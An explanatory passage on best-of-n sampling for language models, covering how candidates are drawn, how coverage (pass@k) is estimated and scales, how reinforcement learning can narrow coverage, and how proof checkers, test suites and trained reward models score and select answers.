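# Best-of-n sampling with a verifier: how one answer from a language model is chosen out of many

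## What best-of-n sampling is

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. A system sends the same prompt to the model n times, scores each answer with a second program, and returns the one with the highest score. The number n is often 4, 16 or 64, and in research it sometimes runs to thousands. The method takes roughly n times the computation of a single answer, plus the computation needed for scoring. Researchers consider it a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers a question rather than when developers train it. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on combining several scoring models, describes best-of-n as a key ingredient of many such approaches.

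### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, write in compact form and which looks like this when spelled out:

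P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one answer from that distribution. If a second run draws a different token early on, the rest of the answer may change too, so a sum that was right the first time can come out wrong.

A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The model produces a raw score for every possible token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the same tokens get about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they get about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so in principle every run gives the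 same answer.

A low temperature is often better for generating a single answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a temperature of 0 for its final evaluations because higher values did worse. Best-of-n needs a higher temperature so that the n answers differ. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a temperature of 0 gave the best results when the model had one guess per problem, and 0.7 was best when it had 100. The best temperature generally rises with the number of samples. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found this for computer programs, but also found that solve rates barely changed over a wide range of temperatures, so the exact value probably matters less than keeping it well above zero.

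### The four steps

1. **Draw.** The language model, in this role called the generator, produces n complete answers to the same prompt. Each one is a candidate. The draws are independent, so nothing in one candidate influences another.
2. **Score.** A verifier takes the prompt and one candidate at a time and gives each candidate a number.
3. **Select.** The system finds the highest number.
4. **Return.** The user receives that candidate, word for word as the generator wrote it. The other n − 1 are the discarded candidates, and the user normally never sees them.

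In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define best-of-n sampling as drawing y₁, …, yₙ independently from the model's distribution for the prompt x and returning the yₖ with the largest reward r(x, yₖ).

In an invented example with n = 5, the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. How long is the journey?", and the verifier scores each candidate between 0 and 1.

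| Candidate | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 9 to 12 is 3 hours, and from 15 to 40 is 25 minutes, so 3 hours 25 minutes. | 0.08 |
| 2 | From 9:40 to 11:40 is 2 hours, and from 11:40 to 12:15 is 35 minutes, so 2 hours 35 minutes. | 0.93 |
| 3 | 2 hours 35 minutes. | 0.71 |
| 4 | 12.15 − 9.40 = 2.75, so 2 hours 75 minutes, which is 3 hours 15 minutes. | 0.22 |
| 5 | About two and a half hours. | 0.46 |

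The system returns candidate 2. If it had drawn only one candidate, the user would have received candidate 1, which is wrong. Candidate 3 is also correct, but the system discards it because it returns only the candidate with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so the system would still choose candidate 2 if every score were 0.05 lower. A drawback is that if all five candidates had been wrong, the plain version of the method would still have returned the one with the highest score.

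A verifier is anything that scores candidates, or that accepts some and rejects others. For code it can be a test suite, and for a formal proof, a proof checker. Elsewhere it is usually another language model, either trained or just prompted to grade answers. Such models make mistakes, but they are faster and cheaper than human experts.

A reward model is a verifier that developers train, often on human preferences, to give each answer a numerical score for quality. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the standard form, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, and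 a gap of 2 about 88%.

### Methods that look similar

A model can also use extra computation on one long answer, revising as it goes. This is serial compute, because each step builds on the ones before it. Best-of-n is parallel compute. The model generates each candidate separately, so finding a mistake in candidate 3 does not improve candidate 4. The two are easy to combine, because each candidate can itself be a long chain of reasoning. For agents, which are models that act through software tools, a candidate is a whole attempt at the task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on real software bugs, and each sample was an entire back-and-forth between the model and its tools. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) treats parallel sampling and sequential revision as separate strategies that one agent can use together.

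Other systems merge their candidates. In *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues argue that picking a single winner throws away useful information in the rest, so they have a judge model write a new answer from the best parts of all of them. The final answer is then not one of the generator's own samples. Phrases like "combining the best of both responses" can leak into the merged answer, so the merging instructions in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, forbid any mention of the candidates.

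Majority voting is closer to best-of-n, but it has no verifier. The system counts the final answers and returns the most common one. In the train example, that would be 2 hours 35 minutes, with two of the five votes. Voting fails when the generator usually makes the same mistake, and a good verifier can do much better. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, with 32 candidates per prompt. Voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, while a trained verifier did so 3.1% of the time. These figures cover only prompts with at least one right and one wrong candidate, so they measure only how well each method chooses between candidates.

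Finally, best-of-n can be confused with a training method. Developers often draw many answers, keep the best, and train the generator on them. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this rejection sampling and counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind. Beirami and colleagues mention Meta's Llama 2 as an example. Rejection sampling selects answers once, during development, and changes the model, whereas best-of-n selects again for every prompt and leaves the model unchanged. This difference affects what makes a good reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. The same reward model can do worse than a less accurate one when developers use it for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs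 and trains it to make high-reward outputs more likely.

Papers use the term "rejection sampling" in different ways. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses it as another name for best-of-n. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for a procedure that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts something, so the number of draws isn't known in advance.

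### Early history

Two papers from the autumn of 2020 already describe the method. Nichols and colleagues built a game in which a person and a language model take turns adding lines to a story. Their generator often wrote nonsense, and a larger model would have needed much more memory, so they had the generator write several continuations and trained a second model, the ranker, to choose among them. They trained the ranker on players' choices of their favourite among ten continuations and on stories posted online, where the true next sentence counted as the right choice and later sentences from the same story counted as wrong ones. Crowdworkers judged 39.8% of the generator's continuations acceptable on average, and 62% when the ranker chose one out of nine. The ranker matched the person's own pick only 23% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so avoiding bad continuations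 was apparently enough to improve the results.

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it mainly for reinforcement learning. They used best-of-n to test how far a score could be trusted, by picking the highest-scoring summary from larger and larger samples and asking people to judge it. Selecting by ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, stopped producing improvements sooner than selecting by the reward models did, and at a much lower level of human approval.

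In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to school mathematics, using a verifier trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At the end of that year Nakano and colleagues applied best-of-n to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it found. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and returned the one that their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers 58% of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that the web is unpredictable, and 64 attempts let the system visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight. Best-of-64 also uses more computation, so the two methods were not compared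 on equal terms.

AlphaCode, which Li and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, used far more samples, generating up to millions of programs for each programming contest problem. It ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, and the researchers' rules allowed only ten submissions. So the system ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. In ten simulated contests, AlphaCode placed on average within the top 54.3% of participants, about the middle of the field. Because it groups programs and can submit up to ten, its method is related to best-of-n sampling but is not a pure case of it.

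Best-of-n has stayed in use since. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it the most popular test-time method that relies on a verifier.

### What has to go right

Brown and colleagues trace the success of repeated sampling to coverage, which means the generator produces at least one good candidate among the n, and precision, which means the system can recognize that candidate among the others. AlphaCode had trouble with both. On roughly a tenth of the problems, none of its programs passed even the example tests, so no selection method could have helped. On many others, thousands of programs passed, and the difficulty was choosing among them. Recognizing a good candidate remains hard, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) identifies it as one of two bottlenecks in parallel sampling, along with the delay of generating so many full solutions.

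A toy case from Beirami and colleagues shows how much best-of-n sampling depends on the verifier. In it, a model gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. At least one of five candidates is right in 31 cases out of 32, so a verifier that always scores the right answer higher selects it about 97% of the time. If the verifier always scores the wrong answer higher, the user gets the right answer only when all five candidates are right, which happens in one case out of 32. A single draw with no verifier would be right half the time.

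## Drawing the candidates

Coverage is the chance that at least one of the n candidates is right. It limits how often any verifier can choose a right answer, so it is important to know before scoring starts.

### The chance that at least one is right

Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that one candidate is correct. That candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all n candidates are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one is right:

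coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate is independently correct with probability p = 0.3, then all eight candidates fail with probability 0.7⁸ = 0.058, so coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is 94.2%. With p = 0.02, a hundred candidates all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.133, so coverage is 86.7%. When p is small, 50% coverage takes about 0.7/p candidates and 95% coverage takes about 3/p, so halving p doubles the number needed.

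Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They show three programming problems that a single Codex program solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives these coverages:

| Chance per candidate | 1 candidate | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
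| 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |

Extra candidates are wasted on the easiest problem. On the hardest, ten candidates barely help and a thousand almost settle it.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that p stays the same. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which later attempts learn from earlier ones, such as repairing a program after seeing its error message. Plain best-of-n satisfies the assumption, but independence doesn't raise p. Suppose a user asks for sales figures for "last quarter", meaning the company's financial quarter, but the model reads it as the calendar quarter in 999 draws out of 1,000. A hundred candidates will then include a right one only 9.5% of the time. The candidates may differ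 in wording and layout, but nearly all of them will share the same misreading.

Putting a benchmark's average accuracy into the formula is also a mistake. A model with p = 0.3 on every problem reaches 94.2% coverage with eight candidates. If a model instead has p = 0.6 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest, its average accuracy is the same 30%, but its coverage can't exceed 50% however many candidates are drawn.

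### Estimating coverage from samples

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate coverage from samples. They usually write k for the number of candidates and call coverage pass@k. The obvious method is to draw k candidates for each problem and check whether any is correct. This gives the right result on average, but it is noisy because each problem contributes only a yes or a no.

Chen and colleagues instead drew more candidates than they needed, N = 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and counted the number c that were correct. They then worked out what share of all possible sets of k candidates would include at least one correct one:

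pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N, and the benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If 3 of 10 candidates are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible sets, of which 21 contain only wrong candidates, so the estimate is 91.7%.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Any k of the N candidates are independent draws, so the probability that all k are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over many sets of k reduces the noise without changing this expected value.

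Substituting c/N for p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates coverage on average. Suppose p = 0.5 and k = 2, so the true coverage is 75%, and a researcher draws only two candidates. The substitution gives 0% when both are wrong, 75% when one is right and 100% when both are right, which averages 62.5%. The unbiased formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which averages 75%. The substitution gives a lower average because it is equivalent to drawing k times from the N candidates with replacement, so it can count one failure twice. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when N is more than five times k. A team that used the substitution could make its model look better just by drawing more samples.

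The unbiased formula works only for k up to N, so estimating coverage at 10,000 candidates requires drawing at least 10,000 or extrapolating from fewer.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure assumes that whenever any of the 100 samples passes the tests, a passing one is chosen.

### How far coverage can rise

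In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues measured how far this goes. The title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type out any given text if they hit keys at random for long enough. A language model that gives every text some probability would likewise solve everything with unlimited samples, so the useful question is how much it solves with an affordable number. The researchers tested five tasks:

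| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 128 | Final answer matches the key |
| MATH, harder mathematics | 128 | Final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH, formal theorems | 130 | The Lean proof checker accepts the proof |
| CodeContests, programming contests | 140 | The program passes all the test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite, real software bugs | 300 | The edited code passes the project's tests |

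On the first four tasks, they drew 10,000 candidates per problem from two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On SWE-bench Lite, they drew 250 attempts per bug from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat all three models on every task when each model had one attempt, but all three overtook GPT-4o's single attempt when they were given enough attempts.

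On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. That comparison favours repeated sampling, because a bug counts towards the 56% if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests. In a thesis that extends the work, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, Brown (2025) notes that a model does not have those tests while working on the bug, so a real system would still have to pick one of the 250 attempts.

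Weak models often made the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But all eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples per problem, so their p was effectively zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw too little code in training.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, particularly in arithmetic, so the researchers read 105 of the worked solutions that led to correct GSM8K answers. Over 90% used valid reasoning. The researchers also found a mistake in the answer key, on the only GSM8K problem where none of the 70B model's 10,000 attempts matched the key.

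Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve often describes how coverage c grows with the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ)

Both a and b are negative. Coverage with one sample is eᵃ, and b determines how fast coverage rises towards 100%. The two SWE-bench figures, 15.9% at k = 1 and 56% at k = 250, correspond to a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. With those values the curve predicts 27% for five attempts, and the researchers measured 29.6%. The fit is looser elsewhere, and worst on MiniF2F-MATH. In the thesis, Brown used 1,000 samples to forecast coverage at 10,000, with an average error of 3.84% over all tasks and 2.53% without MiniF2F-MATH.

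Repeated sampling can also be the cheaper option. Using the same agent software and 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by the DeepSeek model with single attempts by two stronger ones:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

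The DeepSeek figure also measures coverage, so it leaves out the difficulty of choosing among the five. Which model size does better for the same amount of computation depends on the task. The 8B Llama model covered more problems than the 70B model on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70B model almost always did better on CodeContests.

On MATH, where no automatic checker was available, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44% as the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct increased from 100 to 10,000. Over the same range, the best of three selection methods improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The methods were majority voting, choosing by reward model score, and voting weighted by those scores. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer but the system returned a different one. For some problems, as few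 as one in 10,000 samples was correct, so majority voting would not select it.

### Why the gains slow down

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out to explain a puzzle in the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted. On any one problem, the chance that all k candidates fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single candidate is correct. This decays exponentially, shrinking by the same factor with every extra candidate. Over a whole benchmark, though, the shortfall shrinks as a power law, which is much slower: each reduction by a fixed factor takes ten times as many candidates. (The shortfall here is −log(pass@k), which is close to the failure rate when that rate is small.) The researchers found both patterns in Pythia's results on 128 MATH problems.

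This happens because of how p varies between problems. After k candidates, the model has probably solved the problems whose p is well above 1/k and probably not those whose p is well below it. The share still unsolved is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Each hard problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k, but for some problems it falls so slowly that it is still close to 1, and those problems come to dominate the average.

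Suppose p, the chance that a single candidate is correct, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a benchmark's problems. The average chance that all k candidates are wrong is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% for 9 candidates and 1% for 99. But for a single problem with p = 0.3, that chance falls from 4% with 9 candidates to less than one in a thousand trillion with 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like C·pᵇ⁻¹, with b positive, then for large k

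−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the results implies that kind of crowding near zero. The even spread is the case b = 1. (Their b is positive where Brown and colleagues' is negative, but the curve is the same.) A smaller b means more problems with a tiny p, and slower progress. With the SWE-bench value of about 0.21, ten times as many attempts reduce −log(pass@k) by only 38%. If the trend held, going from 250 attempts to 2,500 would raise coverage from 56% to about 70%.

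The trend need not hold. If some problems have p = 0, coverage levels off below 100%, and if no problem has a very small p, coverage rises faster than a power law. Kazdan and colleagues also criticize the usual extrapolation method, fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales. The points on that line all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the results at small k may follow a different trend from those at large k. They instead estimate how p varies across problems by fitting a beta distribution, a standard family of bell-shaped or U-shaped curves, to the number of successes on each problem. They also spend more of their samples on the hardest problems, since the easy ones provide almost no information about coverage at large k. Their forecasts came much closer than those of the older methods to the results from 10,000 real samples per problem.

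### Making the candidates differ

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get variety. Like Cobbe and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that larger sets of samples need a higher temperature. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100. Brown and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.6 on four of their tasks. For SWE-bench Lite, they tried 1.0 to 1.8 on 50 of the bugs and settled on 1.6, which would usually seem far too high. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. This lets a system raise the temperature with less risk of nonsense, but it also removes some rare choices that might have led to a correct answer.

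Temperature works one token at a time, so it may do little about a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer. Brown and colleagues used only temperature to vary their samples and named this as something to improve. They point to AlphaCode, which put different descriptive tags in the prompt for different samples. A system could also reword the question, ask for a different method, or change the worked examples in the prompt.

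Splitting the draws between differently worded prompts can matter more than temperature. Suppose the original prompt has p = 0.001 because the model misreads it, a reworded version has p = 0.3, and nobody knows which is better. Using one prompt for all eight draws gives coverage of either 0.8% or 94.2%, so picking the prompt at random gives 47.5% on average. Using each prompt for four draws gives 76.1%. An even split is never worse on average than picking one prompt at random, and it is better whenever the prompts differ in p. It can still give lower coverage than using only a prompt already known to be good, and a careless rewording can change what the user asked for.

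The same arithmetic applies when several models generate the candidates. Two models that make different mistakes can cover more problems than one model sampled twice as often. In the thesis, Brown tried this on SWE-bench by pooling attempts from systems other teams had already submitted to the benchmark. But two models trained on similar data may fail on the same problems, in which case the second adds little.

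### Whether further training narrows the range

After a language model learns to predict text, developers often improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This raises the accuracy of a single answer. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether it also makes the model worse at finding the rare solutions that a large set of candidates is meant to include.

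Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's recovered only a little of the loss.

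The likely cause is that the model learns only from answers it happens to write during training. In a common setup, it writes eight answers per problem, and each is compared with the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows from the equations that the model learns nothing from a group if all eight answers are wrong, because none differs from the average. With p = 0.01, all eight are wrong 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the network, and the model can stop producing the rare correct answer before it has ever been rewarded for it.

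Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tested this account with a 7-billion-parameter model. Zhou also tried a simple safeguard. Before training on a problem, the system draws eight answers from the original model, and if none is correct, it holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. Coverage on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, came out as follows:

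| Candidates per problem | Original model | After ordinary training | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

For someone who plans to draw 16 candidates, the ordinary trained model is clearly the better generator. It falls behind the original model only somewhere between 64 and 256 candidates, and then by less than a point. But gains on some problems mask a large loss on others. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou looked at those the original model solved rarely but could usually solve within 256 tries. On these, ordinary training cut pass@256 by 39 points.

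The size of the effect varies a lot, and some of the evidence is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 while pass@1 rose by 2.1 points. The test had 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 amounts to one problem.

Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 samples, so training had made solutions it could already produce more likely to be drawn. The paper also finds that longer training modestly improves the reasoning itself.

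In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Much of the loss came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their explanation follows from the coverage formula. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem cannot widen coverage and can only make the answers more alike. When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

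Training on a stronger model's solutions can also widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way had wider coverage than the original at every k. Cai and colleagues needed only a few such solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems, ten that the model needed just over 32 tries to solve and ten that it could not quite solve in 256. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five open models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The narrowing of coverage therefore looks like an avoidable fault of the usual training recipe. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so anyone building on a larger commercial model would have to measure its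 coverage directly at the planned n.

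## Scoring the candidates and selecting one

A right answer among the candidates helps the user only if the system picks it. Verifiers can pick it out because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in a grid can take an hour but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. Checking a legal argument, however, may be nearly as hard as writing one, and verifiers are less reliable on such tasks.

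### What a verifier's mistakes cost

A verifier can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose the generator draws n = 8 candidates, each right with probability p = 0.3. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all eight if the verifier accepts none.

- A candidate is right and accepted with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
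- A candidate is wrong and accepted with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.
- The verifier therefore accepts 34% of candidates, and 0.27/0.34 = 79.4% of those are right.
- It accepts at least one of the eight with probability 1 − 0.66⁸ = 96.4%.

Selected accuracy, the chance that the returned candidate is right, is about 77%, while coverage is 94.2%. Drawing more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't change the share of accepted candidates that are right. Selected accuracy therefore can't exceed 79.4%, however large n grows.

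The same verifier does much worse on a harder problem. With p = 0.02, a candidate is both right and accepted with probability 0.018, and both wrong and accepted with probability 0.098, so the ceiling on accuracy is about 16%. A hundred candidates would include at least one right answer 86.7% of the time, but most of the answers the verifier accepts would be wrong because wrong candidates are so common.

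The two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful, as these ceilings show:

| Verifier | Ceiling at p = 0.3 | Ceiling at p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 79.4% | 15.5% |
| Accepts 100% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 81.1% | 16.9% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 1% of wrong answers | 97.5% | 64.7% |

When the verifier rejects a right answer, the system mostly just needs to draw more samples. Accepting wrong answers lowers the highest accuracy the system can reach, and drawing more samples cannot make up for that. For hard problems, a builder should care most about how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

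### Proof checkers and test suites

The most trustworthy verifier is a proof checker. The generator writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, unless the checker itself has a bug. Errors usually come from the statement, since someone who leaves out a condition when translating a problem into Lean may get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Checking a proof normally takes much less computation than finding one, but translating a problem can take a lot of work, and most questions people ask have no formal version.

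With such a verifier, coverage is the only limit, so further gains have to come from better candidates. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics chips, on which a verifier can score every attempt. Best-of-n with independent agents soon stopped improving. Dividing 100 agents into teams of ten that worked together, and keeping the best team's result, did better on 10 of the 12 tasks.

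A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can prove that a program is wrong, but passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. Tests can reject correct programs, for instance by requiring an exact error message that the task never specified. Running them takes milliseconds to many minutes per candidate, and writing good ones takes skilled labour.

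If nobody has written tests, a language model can, but its tests may be wrong. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for code, deals with this by having the model write 40 tests for each software bug and keeping the five with the most support in a majority vote. Tests that every candidate passes don't help choose between them, so *S\** (2025) has a model invent inputs on which the candidates are likely to behave differently.

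The same idea can work outside programming. In *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a language model writes short Python functions that check properties of an answer, and a search looks for the small set of checks that best predicts whether answers are correct. The set found by the search scored up to 55 points higher than the model's first set on a 100-point measure of prediction quality. The checks give the same result every time and a person can read them, but they can test only what code can express.

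### Models trained on right and wrong answers

When no program can check the answer, developers can train a model to estimate whether it is correct. Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern in 2021 with GSM8K, their collection of school mathematics problems, about 7,500 of which they used for training. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a generator from the GPT-3 family on the problems and their worked solutions. They stopped after two passes, because with more training its solutions became too alike.
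2. They drew 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer. This produced about 750,000 labelled examples without anyone having to read them.
3. They trained a second model on these examples to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

For each test problem, they drew 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest estimate. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. But if the computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model. With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit, probably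 because it memorized the right answers before it learned to recognize sound reasoning.

The researchers also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suggest that the verifier often relied on rough signs of quality and did not check the reasoning thoroughly. Another reason, shown in the worked example above, is that a better generator raises p, which raises the ceiling for any given verifier.

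With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then fell as more were added. The researchers suspected that larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly, a problem discussed in a later section.

Labelling solutions by their final answer takes little work, but it introduces errors. A solution can contain two mistakes that cancel out, and the verifier then learns to give bad reasoning a high score. Cobbe and colleagues got better results when they trained the verifier to make a prediction after every token. It learned more slowly this way, but it was less likely to memorize answers.

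In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) made more use of wrong solutions. Over three rounds, they trained the generator on its own correct solutions and collected all its solutions, including the wrong ones, for the verifier. They then trained the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, so that it learned to give the correct one a higher probability. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot and so more useful for training. Test accuracy on standard mathematics and programming benchmarks was 4 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods.

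A trained verifier takes little compute to run because it processes a finished solution in one pass and generates no text. Its main weakness is that it may fail when the problems or the generator's style of answer differ from those in its training data.

### Models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. It can show where the reasoning went wrong and can penalize a right answer that came from a bad argument. To train one, developers can pay people to mark each step, which is expensive, or have a generator complete the solution many times from a given step and use the share of correct completions as that step's label. The second method takes less human labour but a lot of computation, and its labels are noisy because a strong generator may reach the right answer even after a bad step.

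The system must also combine the step scores into one number. Multiplying them penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 10-step solution gets 0.82 and a 30-step solution gets 0.55. Using the lowest step score avoids this penalty, but then a single step wrongly scored low can give a good solution a low score.

### Preference reward models

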